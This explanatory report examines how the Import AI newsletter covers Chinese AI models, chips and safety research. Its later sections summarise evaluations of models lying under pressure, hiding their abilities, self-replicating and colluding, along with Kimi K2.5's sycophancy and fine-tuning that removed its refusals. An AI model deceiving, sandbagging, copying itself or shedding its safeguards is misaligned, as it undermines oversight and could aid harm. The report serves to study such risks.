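# Import AI's coverage of Chinese AI research

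## What is Import AI, and which Chinese research does it read?

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, has written it since 2016. For nearly all of that time he has also worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a typical issue, Clark summarises a handful of new papers, datasets and models, gives an opinion of each, and closes with a short science fiction story. He has covered Chinese work almost from the start. The sixth issue had an item on Paddle, a free toolkit from the Chinese search company Baidu for building AI software, and the newsletter now features language models from China most months.

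### The writer and the readers

Clark says the aim is to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people, on the theory that closing information gaps helps societies stay stable through a period of great change. The newsletter is free, with extras for paying subscribers. By the autumn of 2026, when Clark published *Import AI 480*, the weekly newsletter had been running for a little over ten years and had averaged about nine issues every ten weeks.

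Readership figures come from biographies of Clark, which don't break the totals down by profession. The one on Import AI's website, which still lists an older job title, gives 70,000 readers a week. A newer one, on *Unfinished Revolutions*, an events page from Oxford's Schwarzman Centre, gives more than 100,000. The early issues were plainly written for people who build things, since they contain code snippets and advice on which lecture to watch. In October 2026 Clark filled a whole issue with a lecture he had just given to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok.

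Before 2016 Clark covered distributed computing for The Register and neural networks for Bloomberg. In *Import AI*'s fourth issue, he told readers that he was joining OpenAI as strategy and communications director and would keep the newsletter going in his spare time. He later became OpenAI's policy director, then left and co-founded Anthropic, where he was head of policy. *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* (Ekpotu, 2026) dates his current post, Head of Public Benefit, to 11 March 2026. In that post he runs the Anthropic Institute, a group of engineers, economists and social scientists who study the challenges that powerful AI brings. His public roles have included a seat on the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024.

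Clark, who reviews DeepSeek and Moonshot for this audience, helps run Anthropic, one of their competitors. In issue 479 he reported a test of how well AI systems act under time pressure, which included two of Anthropic's Claude models as well as DeepSeek's V4.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. He addressed his double role in issue 477, where he described himself as a narrator of AI, an agent behind it and a translator between communities, and said he was trying to be clear about his own culpability. Only a comparison with outside evidence can show whether his job slants his coverage of China.

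### How an item works

In 2016 an item was usually one paragraph with a joke and some links. By early 2019 Clark had settled on the form he still uses, as in an item from that period on the Chinese internet company Tencent. An item opens with a headline and, beneath it, a one-line gloss between ellipses. Short labelled passages then describe what the researchers built and how well it performed, often with quotations from the paper. Next, under the heading "Why this matters", Clark interprets the work. The item ends with links, each with its host in brackets. The host is usually arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers, or GitHub, a site where developers share code.

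The Tencent item, in *Import AI 129*, was about a collection of 18 million labelled images. Clark reported that a model using this collection had reached 80.73% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models) that tests whether a model can name what a picture shows. He noted that this beat a Google system trained on about 300 million images, and wrote that it was not clear to him why Tencent did better with so much less data. Such doubts are useful to a reader who will never open the paper, but they also show the limit of the method, because Clark did not try to resolve this one.

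Two other terms recur in the items on China. The frontier is the level of the most capable models at a given time, so a model at the frontier one spring may be well behind it by the next. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are publicly available. Users can reach Claude and ChatGPT only through their makers' services, but many of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight. That is one reason they are easy to write about from abroad, since foreign readers can download them and don't have to rely on the company's description.

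Clark did not write everything in the archive. The same 2019 issue includes an AI policy section by Matthew van der Merwe, which Clark edited lightly.

### One item in full: DeepSeek's first language models

In January 2024, a year before DeepSeek-R1 made DeepSeek famous, Clark wrote about 350 words on the company's first family of general language models in *Import AI 356*. The headline described "a really good LLaMa-style language model". LLaMA is a series of open-weight models from Meta, and was then the usual starting point for anyone building an open model.

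DeepSeek trained two models, with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), mostly in Chinese and English. The design stayed close to LLaMA's, but Clark singled out one change. LLaMA's learning rate, which controls how far the model's parameters move at each training step, falls along a smooth curve, whereas DeepSeek lowered its rate in stages. DeepSeek then taught the models to follow instructions with about 1.5 million example conversations. Of the examples meant to make the models helpful, roughly 47% were math problems, 31% general language tasks and 22% coding exercises. Finally, DeepSeek used direct preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. DeepSeek found that this improved open-ended writing and hardly changed scores on standard benchmarks.

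Clark reported that the 67-billion-parameter model beat Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on most of DeepSeek's English tests and all of its Chinese ones. On three further tests, covering programming problems, a Hungarian mathematics exam and following precise instructions, it beat several other Chinese models but came a distant second to OpenAI's GPT-4.

In "Why this matters", Clark wrote that language models were now "a broadly disseminated and understood technology", with numerous teams around the world able to carry out the whole process, from gathering data to adjusting the system to human preferences. He treated DeepSeek as another example of this know-how spreading and did not discuss China specifically there.

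The evidence supports that lesson for models of LLaMA 2's class, but not for frontier models. DeepSeek, a company that most Western readers had never heard of, had matched Meta's best open-weight model by following a design that Meta had published, as one would expect if the basic recipe had become common knowledge. But DeepSeek's model trailed GPT-4 in the same results, which suggests that some knowledge had not spread or that DeepSeek lacked the necessary resources.

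The item also shows how Clark handles a company's own numbers. He wrote that the models' performance was "claimed" to rival ChatGPT 3.5, rightly, since DeepSeek made the comparisons itself. He did not describe any test of his own, though he linked to a page where readers could try the model. He gave rankings but no scores, so readers learn that DeepSeek beat LLaMA 2 but not by how much.

Clark includes his own inferences outside "Why this matters" as well as inside it. DeepSeek described its safety data as covering "various sensitive topics". Clark added in brackets that, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company, some of the data would align the model with the Communist Party's preferences, and he advised readers not to ask about Tiananmen. That is a reasonable guess about a company under Chinese censorship law, but Clark gives no evidence for it in the item, and a quick reader could mistake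 it for one of the paper's findings.

Clark doesn't discuss scaling, or how performance changes as developers add parameters, data and computing power, even though the word is in the paper's title. He also doesn't mention how many chips DeepSeek used, what the training cost, or who paid for it. *Deepseek*, published in ChinaTalk, another English-language newsletter, is an annotated translation of an interview with the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. It explains that all of DeepSeek's funding came from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund last valued at $8 billion, that the company had no plans to raise money elsewhere, and that it had committed to releasing all its models openly. These facts, which reached English readers through the translation, were at least as useful as the learning-rate schedule for judging whether DeepSeek's work was a one-off or the start of something.

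### English sources

Clark appears to work from English sources. The DeepSeek item links to an English paper, a code repository and the company's website, and the Tencent item links to an English paper and a repository. The most recent long item on a Chinese laboratory, in issue 474, is based on an English blog post by Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models. The greeting at the top of recent issues describes Import AI as running on "arXiv, cappuccinos, and feedback from readers". In issues 1 to 10, 129, 356 and 474 to 480, no item cites a Chinese-language text or mentions a translation. Those nineteen issues are about 4% of the archive and cluster at its two ends, so there may well be exceptions in between, but the general habit is not in much doubt.

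In the newsletter ChinAI, by contrast, the researcher Jeffrey Ding publishes translations of Chinese writing on AI. Ding (2019) reported in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* that Chinese outlets translated and analysed big Western developments within a day or two, because the country's technology press was crowded and competitive. According to The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019), which summarised his findings, most Chinese researchers could also read English, while little Chinese writing reached Western readers. Machine translation has improved enormously since then, so language is probably now a smaller barrier than attention, since someone still has to look for the Chinese text.

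In Import AI, "Chinese research" means what Chinese teams publish in English on platforms that foreigners already use. This limits its coverage of technical work less than its coverage of everything around the technology, because researchers who want an international reputation have to publish in English anyway, and a downloadable model behaves the same whatever language it was announced in. News of a company's finances, a ministry's plans or an argument between Chinese scientists will mostly appear in Chinese first, and a laboratory with no interest in foreign readers may not appear in Import AI at all.

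Within that limit, the newsletter covers a wide range of work. Some of it comes from universities, such as Fudan University's dataset for following pedestrians through crowds in *Import AI 419*. Some comes from universities working with companies, such as a 2019 paper on detecting body posture by three universities and the facial recognition firm Megvii. Clark has also highlighted engineering work in his headlines, including ByteDance's training run on 10,000 graphics processors in *Import AI 363* and Huawei's training of a model on more than 8,000 of its own Ascend chips in *Import AI 409* (2025). He regularly covers model releases, and in the headline of *Import AI 421* he called Moonshot's Kimi 2 "a great Chinese open weight model".

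Clark occasionally reads a document for what it reveals about intentions. In *Import AI 290*, Clark (2022) covered a long position paper on large models by a big group of Chinese researchers. He found its contents much like those of an earlier Stanford report but told readers to pay attention anyway. He took it as a sign that well-funded researchers with government links wanted to build very large models, whereas in the West private companies did most of that work. Chinese sources would have helped a great deal with this kind of reading, since budgets and official plans are better evidence of a state's intentions than a survey paper.

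*The Mind at the Frontier* (2026), a post on a personal blog, counts Chinese AI as a theme in 15 of the 50 Import AI issues from 403 to 452. This is a rough estimate of its share of the newsletter, since it relies on one reader's judgement of what qualifies as a theme.

A tally of items about Chinese laboratories would miss a growing part of the coverage. From issue 474 to issue 480, only the Zhipu item was about a Chinese laboratory's own work. It described how the company's engineers used an agent running on GLM-5.3, their strongest model, to prepare a smaller and faster version for release. The job took less than two weeks and tripled the system's throughput. Elsewhere in those issues, Chinese models appear in items about other companies' products. When the American startup Reflection announced an open-weight model called Beam, Clark compared it with GLM-5.3 on a programming benchmark,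 where Beam scored 44.4 and GLM-5.3 61, and put "worse-than-Chinese" in the headline. He did the same with a new model from the French company Mistral. Periodic Labs, a startup that wants AI to run physics and chemistry experiments, built its own model by training Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 further, which Clark mentioned in half a sentence.

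## What has it told readers about the strength of Chinese models?

Since 2024, Clark has told readers fairly consistently that the best Chinese models are modestly behind the strongest American ones and are often the best models anyone can download. He departed from this view most clearly in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 led him to question whether Western companies had much of a lead.

### Before DeepSeek-R1

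Chinese laboratories were already building very large language models in 2021. That year, according to the news site The Decoder, Huawei showed one with 200 billion parameters and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence showed one with 1.75 trillion. In 2022 Tsinghua University presented GLM-130B, a forerunner of Zhipu's GLM models. In its developers' own tests, it beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which was then two years old.

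In the spring of 2024, Clark (2024) called DeepSeek-V2 "surprisingly powerful" in *Import AI 372*. It scored 43.6% on a mathematics benchmark, against 42.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3, which Meta had released weeks before. Four months earlier, DeepSeek's first models had been competing with the older LLaMA 2. Clark predicted that "Made in China" would become as familiar a label for AI models as for electric cars and drones.

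He also wrote that DeepSeek-V2 competed with "other frontier systems", which was generous. The Western systems he listed were LLaMA 3, Mixtral and DBRX, all open-weight, while the most capable models at the time were closed ones such as GPT-4. A lead of 1.4 points over LLaMA 3 showed only that DeepSeek had matched the best Western open-weight models.

### DeepSeek-R1

In *Import AI 397*, on 27 January 2025, Clark covered DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the best-known reasoning model, o1, a few months earlier. Clark wrote that R1 "broadly matches" o1 on a range of reasoning tasks and so challenges the idea that Western companies are far ahead. He gave no scores for R1 itself and spent most of the item on how DeepSeek had made it.

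DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3, a model of about 700 billion parameters. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only part of its parameters for each piece of text, which makes it cheaper to run. In Clark's account, DeepSeek then took four steps:

1. It fine-tuned V3, or trained it further, on a small number of long chains of thought. The next step could then start from a model that already reasoned at length.
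2. It applied reinforcement learning on a large scale. In this method a model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. DeepSeek chose problems in coding, mathematics, science and logic that had clear solutions, so it could tell good attempts from bad ones.
3. It used the improved model to produce a new set of worked examples, and added material on writing, role-playing and other general tasks.
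4. It went back to V3 and fine-tuned it on this collection, going through the data twice.

In the last step, DeepSeek started again from the original V3, even though it had already improved that model. It could do this because the examples recorded how the improved model reasoned, and the original V3 could learn that by training on them.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned several smaller models from Meta's Llama family and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family on the same 800,000 samples. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Two of the distilled models, Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, came close to o1-mini, the smaller version of OpenAI's o1, on competitive programming problems. The distilled models also beat o1-mini on a mathematics benchmark. None of them had gone through a large reinforcement learning programme of its own.

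Clark called this the "most underhyped part" of the release. He argued that a government or company that wanted to limit the spread of such systems could no longer do it by controlling chips and electricity alone. It would also have to guard what the strongest models wrote, because everyone else could train on their chains of thought. OpenAI had partly done this by hiding o1's chains of thought. With R1's release, Clark wrote, "AI capabilities worldwide just took a one-way ratchet forward". Anyone could now download the model for free and generate the samples at home, and DeepSeek had also published its reinforcement learning method.

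He was right that nobody could reverse the release, since no one can recall a file that people all over the world have copied. His claim that the method works on "pretty much any LLM" is weaker. DeepSeek had tried it on only two families of models, both good to begin with, and Clark narrowed the claim to "any other sufficiently powerful base model" later in the item. Distillation is also limited by what the stronger model can do, and it brought these models to the level of o1-mini, which was not OpenAI's best. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reasoning ability would spread quickly below the frontier, but much weaker evidence about who would lead at the frontier, which was Clark's opening question.

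Clark's heading for the item mistakenly gave the figure as 800,000 tokens instead of samples. A sample is a whole question with its reasoning and answer, so if the average one ran to 1,000 tokens, the full set would hold 800 million. Read literally, the heading implied that the recipe needed a tiny fraction of the data it used. Clark also described every sample as containing a chain of thought for a reasoning problem, although a passage he quoted from DeepSeek mentions the writing and role-playing data. This error made his own argument look weaker than it was, because DeepSeek used fewer than 800,000 reasoning samples.

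More seriously, Clark did not mention R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. If a model can learn to reason without first seeing anyone's chains of thought, hiding those chains protects a company less than the item implies. Including R1-Zero would have strengthened Clark's case about the spread of these abilities.

### Kimi K2: "a few months behind"

Six months later, in July 2025, Clark called Moonshot's Kimi K2 the most powerful open-weight model available. It is another mixture-of-experts model, with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. He treated its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software, as the most telling. K2 got 65.8, against 72.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 54.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. K2 and Opus 4 were almost level on hard science questions (75.1 to 74.9) and on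 using software tools (66.1 to 67.6).

He added that one early user called K2 the first model since Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they would feel comfortable using in a real product, and another placed it between Claude 3.5 and Claude 4. Moonshot admitted that the service was very slow because of heavy traffic and the size of the model.

Clark concluded that K2 was "a few months behind the US frontier" and that DeepSeek had followed the same pattern. He expected some alarm among policymakers but did not share it. This was a more restrained assessment of DeepSeek than his January one, and he did not comment on the change.

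Clark didn't show how he had arrived at "a few months" either. The coding scores fit it reasonably well, since K2, released in July, scored between OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May. The second user's impression allows for a much longer lag, since Claude 3.5 first appeared in June 2024. Clark also linked only to Moonshot's own announcement for the scores. His estimate was sensible given the limited evidence, but readers could easily have mistaken it for a measurement.

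The next model in the series, Kimi K2.5, was tested more independently. In April 2026, *Import AI 454* covered a study of it by researchers from several universities and research programmes, including Anthropic's fellowship scheme (Clark, 2026). The study focused mainly on safety but also measured ability. In cybersecurity, K2.5 lagged behind the Western frontier models but was well ahead of DeepSeek V3.2. Clark wrote that Chinese models' general capabilities were "somewhat behind the Western frontier, but not that far behind". This was close to the verdict of the previous July, but was now supported by outside testing.

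### Zhipu's model goes to work on itself

The item on Zhipu's agent in issue 474 was about a different kind of strength, how much a model can help the company that made it. Engineers set the agent's goals and limits. The agent then analysed the software that serves the model to users, formed hypotheses about what was slowing it down, changed the code, and used a test environment to check whether each change had worked.

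Clark also passed on Zhipu's published advice on making such a loop effective. The feedback should point to a specific piece of code or setting, so that the agent can narrow down the problem. It should be quick and use few resources, so that the agent wastes little effort on a bad idea. It should also be based on objective tests, such as a comparison with a reference version known to be correct.

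Clark presented this as Chinese developers starting on the "outer" loop of recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He had used the same phrase about Anthropic earlier in the year. In *Import AI 460*, he distinguished between an AI system designing its own successor unaided and the more ordinary case of AI speeding up a laboratory's work, and cited Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code as a sign of the latter. By his account, Zhipu was on the same path some months later. Its staff seemed to agree, writing that before GLM-4.7 they had used their own models for coding partly out of obligation, and that GLM-5.3 was now "moving steadily toward replacing us".

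The threefold gain in throughput in under two weeks is hard to judge. Zhipu measured it from the "initial baseline", the state of the software when the work began, and early tuning often brings large gains whoever does it. Clark reported no estimate of how long the engineers would have needed without the agent. A benchmark of similar work, in which models write fast, low-level code for graphics processors, offers some outside evidence that Zhipu's models were already strong at this, though not the strongest. GLM-5.2, the previous version, made the test program run 11.14 times faster, as Clark reported in *Import AI 464*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed 4.34 times, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable reached 14.4 and 18.71.

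### "Worse-than-Chinese"

Two issues later came the "worse-than-Chinese" headlines on Reflection's Beam and on Mistral's new model, Mistral Large 4. These are the scores that Clark gave, with a dash where he gave none:

| Benchmark | Beam | Mistral Large 4 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (programming) | 44.4 | 62 | 61 | 68 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90.5 | – | 91.7 | – |
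| MCP Atlas (using tools) | 78.7 | – | 84.2 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | – | 28.3 | 41.9 | – |
| Finance Agent V2 (financial analysis) | – | 54.7 | 55.8 | – |

The label suits Beam, which lost on all three tests, badly on programming. Reflection defended Beam's efficiency, saying that it matched the older GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning while using a quarter to a third of the computing power per answer.

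Mistral Large 4 is a closer case. It beat GLM-5.3 by a point on programming, lost by about a point on finance, and fell well behind only on command-line tasks. Clark then wrote that a preference test by Mistral confirmed the rankings, but in the result he quoted, people preferred Mistral's model for computer-aided design and for science and engineering, and rated it level with or close to GLM-5.3 in finance and coding. That result deserves some suspicion because Mistral ran the test, but it does not show that the Chinese model is better. Kimi K3's six-point lead on programming supports the headline better.

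The same issue opened with a test on which Chinese models did badly. Humanity's Sixth Sense, from the startups Elorian and Scale AI, has 522 questions about what a picture or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People scored 93.1 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6. GLM-5.3-Flash got 26.8 and Kimi K3 got 25.5, each about half of Astra's score. The GLM model was the small, fast version, but K3 was Moonshot's flagship.

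This weakness does not extend to all vision tasks. Earlier in 2026, Clark covered a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs of UNESCO heritage sites in China, on which a small Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 81% and people averaged about 67%. Recognising a temple and recalling its dynasty depends largely on having seen enough labelled pictures, while working out what will fit on a shelf does not. The gap between Chinese and American models seems to depend heavily on which of these skills a benchmark tests.

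An even clearer gap appeared in *Import AI 481*, where Clark described FrontierML. This benchmark gives an AI agent a budget for data and computing power, and measures how well it builds models for 21 machine learning tasks. With $10 per task, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight entrant, scored 25.5. With $200, Opus scored 58.8 and Kimi 29.6. The extra money raised the American model's score by more than three times as much as the Chinese model's. Clark reported these figures without comment on China. They are hard to reconcile with a small, uniform lag, and they measure skill at building AI models, the ability he considers most important for future progress.

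The lead over other open-weight models may not last either. In issue 478, Clark reported that a single researcher at the American startup Mirendil had trained a coding model in three and a half months, with less than $10 million of computing power. Mirendil said the model outperformed GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model but not Kimi K3, and that two larger versions still in training had already passed K3. Chinese laboratories are also releasing new models quickly. By 23 November 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was comparing GLM-5.3 with its successor, GLM-5.4, so some of the scores Clark reported that autumn were already out of date.

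### Chips and clusters

Clark also judges Chinese strength by the hardware that supports the models. To understand several of these items, readers need to know about American export controls, which keep Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips in quantity. This gives the companies a strong reason to get more out of the chips they have.

One way is to use shorter numbers. Training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, usually on 16-bit numbers. Four-bit numbers need a quarter of the space and much less energy, but they can represent only 16 values, so rounding errors build up and can spoil the training. HiFloat4 is Huawei's method for limiting these errors. Huawei's researchers compared it with MXFP4, a four-bit format from an industry group called the Open Compute Project, by training three models on Huawei's Ascend chips. The largest was a Qwen model with 30 billion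 parameters.

Clark reported that the models' training error was about 1.0% worse with HiFloat4 than with 16-bit numbers, and about 1.5% worse with MXFP4. HiFloat4 needed one extra technique to keep training stable, while MXFP4 needed three, and HiFloat4's results improved as the models grew. Clark took this as a sign that hardware was maturing and, more tentatively, that export controls were pushing Chinese companies towards efficiency.

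The first inference is reasonable, within limits. Huawei tested its own format on its own chips, so the result shows which format suits an Ascend chip, not how an Ascend chip compares with one from Nvidia. A 30-billion-parameter model is also small beside Kimi K2, and the trend towards better results at larger sizes may not continue that far. Clark was right to hedge his point about export controls with a "perhaps", because Western companies want more efficient arithmetic too, which is why MXFP4 exists.

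He made the same suggestion about the phone maker Xiaomi in *Import AI 461*. Xiaomi had run a trillion-parameter model at 1,000 tokens a second on one machine with eight ordinary graphics processors, partly by using four-bit numbers. Clark said the model was behind the frontier and that its selling point was speed.

The "10k Chinese GPU cluster" in the title of issue 463 belongs to Tencent. The item is mainly about ARGUS, software Tencent wrote to monitor large training runs. When thousands of chips train one model, they regularly have to wait for each other, so one slow chip or bad connection can delay all the rest, and the source of the delay is hard to find. ARGUS records activity at three levels, from data scheduling down to the individual operations on each chip. Tencent had run it for more than six months on over 10,000 processors and described five faults that ARGUS had helped diagnose.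 The largest job mentioned used 12,960 processors to train a mixture-of-experts model.

Clark said that ARGUS was nothing special and that any serious developer would have something like it. It interested him because a company only writes such software once its operations are large and complicated enough to need it. This is a good way to learn about a company that discloses little, but it is less useful for comparing China with the United States. ByteDance had already trained on a similar number of processors by early 2024, as Clark reported at the time. In issue 474, he gave the usual scale for training big models as 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which puts Tencent near the bottom of the range. He did not name the maker of Tencent's processors, and nothing in the item indicates that they were Chinese, though the title could suggest it.

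Issue 464's item on the online retailer JD gives better evidence about Chinese chips in daily use. Clark wrote that JD's catalogue management system handles hundreds of millions of product updates a day on Huawei's Ascend chips, but JD listed training and running models on those chips among its main technical difficulties.

Part of the difficulty is that programmers have to write specialised code to get good performance from any chip. In *Import AI 482*, Clark covered AscendGYM, a benchmark from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute that measures how well AI models can improve such code for Ascend. He called it an ingredient for Chinese recursive self-improvement and a possible way to close the gap with Western chips. Two American models sped up Huawei's chips the most in the institute's tests, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 second. GLM-5.3 came third.

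## What has it reported on Chinese safety, surveillance and military research?

Clark also covers Chinese work on the dangers of AI and Chinese projects that he finds worrying. On 28 July 2025, Clark (2025) wrote in the title of *Import AI 422* that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". His evidence was a single report from Shanghai, and the item drew a public objection within two days.

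### The Shanghai report

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a study of about 100 pages, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models for seven kinds of risk. Eight of the models came from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and ten from Western companies. The lab used a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. Developers can release a model in the green zone, below the yellow line, with ordinary monitoring. A model in the yellow zone, between the two lines, needs stronger safeguards. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend work on it or stop offering it until the risk has come down.

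| Risk | Shanghai AI Lab's rating | What Clark reported |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Green for all models | No model completed an attack from start to finish |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most | Leading models beat experts at spotting errors in biology protocols; most models complied with some openly harmful chemistry requests |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yellow for most | In tests with about 9,000 people, more capable models were more persuasive |
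| Deception | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | He distrusted the tests and skipped the results |
| AI research outside human control | Green for all models | Most models showed no sign of it |
| Self-replication (a model copying itself to other machines) | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | Qwen models carried the greatest risk |
| Collusion between AI agents | Not rated | A small amount, mostly from DeepSeek-R1 |

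The lab found that no model crossed a red line. Clark left out this verdict and the system of zones. He opened by saying that AI systems now posed "some non-trivial CBRN risks", meaning that they might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. His account was somewhat more alarming than the lab's. The lab wrote that it could not rule out a yellow rating for most models in biology and chemistry, and that it would need a more detailed assessment before claiming more.

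Clark explained why he skipped two deception experiments. One was meant to measure whether models lie under pressure, but he thought it mostly measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The other was meant to catch models hiding their abilities, but he thought it mostly measured how well they follow a prompt.

Clark's general lesson, that reasoning models are more capable and therefore less safe, needs more qualification. For persuasion it is close to true by definition, since the lab rated a model as riskier the more it changed people's minds. For self-replication, the worst results came from Qwen models of middling ability with weak safety constraints, while some of the more powerful models did well. In April 2026, Clark took almost the opposite lesson from another study, which he thought supported the idea that "dumber models are less safe". The two lessons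 are compatible, because a model is dangerous only if it is both able to do harm and likely to do it. Greater capability makes a model more able to do harm, while careful training can make it less likely to. Clark didn't connect the two lessons, so someone who read only one of the items would have missed half of this explanation.

The reassuring result on cyberattacks is now out of date. The lab had tested fairly small Western models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, and models have improved much since. A year later, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The simulation had no active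 defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

Clark was most struck that the Shanghai report had "almost a 1:1 overlap" with the risks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google assess when they release models. The overlap is real, but the lab drew on Western work for its list. It cited all three companies in the report's first paragraph, ran some of its tests on software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and copied the design of one experiment from Anthropic and Redwood Research, an American safety group. The results are therefore good evidence for the more important part of Clark's claim, that Chinese researchers had read the Western work closely and took it seriously, but weak evidence that two research communities separately discovered the same dangers.

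### Researchers and regulators

The China Media Project, a group that studies the Chinese press, objected in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). It quoted Clark's title and warned that Chinese regulators mean something quite different by safety.

Its main evidence was a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released in March 2025. They require developers to guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first, though some of the other risks are familiar abroad. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. Sample questions written partly by a body that helped draft the standards treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. No company can legally launch a model in China without filing it with the regulator and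 meeting its standards.

The China Media Project also questioned a pledge on AI safety that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, had signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, saw the pledge as a sign that Chinese and Western developers agreed on safeguards against catastrophic risks. But the Chinese word in the pledge, *anquan*, can mean either "safety" or "security", and ten of the 17 signatories had also contributed to the regulator's standards, so they may have had political security in mind as well.

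The objection refutes Clark's title, which generalized from one laboratory to the whole country, but not the item itself, where he claimed only "some agreement across Chinese and Western researchers about what to study". He also pointed out that the lab had not tested whether models follow Communist Party doctrine, although many Chinese companies do run such tests. The China Media Project didn't mention this. Clark's habit of working from English sources may have made it easier to overgeneralize, since the regulator writes mainly in Chinese.

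Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, gave a more favourable account on the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution. According to the summary of the episode, *Chinese AI*, China has national standards that explicitly address catastrophic risks, including loss of control over AI, and requires more testing before release than any American law does. The required testing seems to be part of the same filing process that the China Media Project criticised. Both accounts can be true, because a government can test models strictly but mainly for political reasons.

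Statements from China's leaders are also ambiguous. At a study session on AI in April 2025, the Politburo repeated an established call for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". The newsletter AI Safety in China took the session as a strong signal that the leadership was paying more attention to safety, but censors and safety researchers could both endorse that phrase.

There is much better evidence that researchers in China study catastrophic risk. Shanghai AI Lab has continued its programme with a new edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which drops biology, chemistry and collusion but has harder cyberattack scenarios and tests safeguards as well as dangers. It also examines whether AI agents go wrong as they add to their own memories and tools. In the same month, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) presented another set of frontier risk tests, *ForesightSafety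 Bench*, from a group that includes the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. CAICT, a government research institute, also runs safety evaluations. ChinAI reported that CAICT found one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to elicit it.

At least one developer, Zhipu, has joined in. Three of the eight contributors listed in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) work for the company, which uses the name Z.AI abroad. The other five are from Concordia AI, which also co-wrote the framework behind the Shanghai tests. Concordia exists partly to coordinate preparations for catastrophic risks across borders, so it has a reason to emphasise common ground, and much of what English readers hear about Chinese safety work comes through it. The Beijing and CAICT projects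 suggest that the field does not depend on Concordia alone. But a published framework doesn't bind anyone, and there is far stronger evidence that the Chinese state enforces rules on political content than that it enforces rules on catastrophic risk.

### How safe is Kimi K2.5?

In issue 454, Clark covered *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, a non-Chinese study of how a Chinese model behaves. The team included Anthropic fellows, people from Constellation, an AI safety centre in California, and researchers from universities in the United States, Britain, Canada and Israel. They compared Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

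They found Kimi about as capable as the two American models in areas where AI could help with weapons, but much less likely to refuse. Kimi also did substantially worse than the American models in an automated audit, in which software puts a model through many situations and scores its conduct. It was more sycophantic, more willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, and more cooperative with users who meant harm.

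The researchers also tested how easily Moonshot's safeguards could be removed. An expert spent about ten hours and less than $500 of computing power on further training. Kimi's refusal rate on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, fell from 100% to 5%, and the model kept nearly all of its abilities. This result has little to do with Moonshot being Chinese, since anyone can retrain an open-weight model, whatever country it comes from. It does mean that a determined user may be able to remove the safeguards from a model they download.

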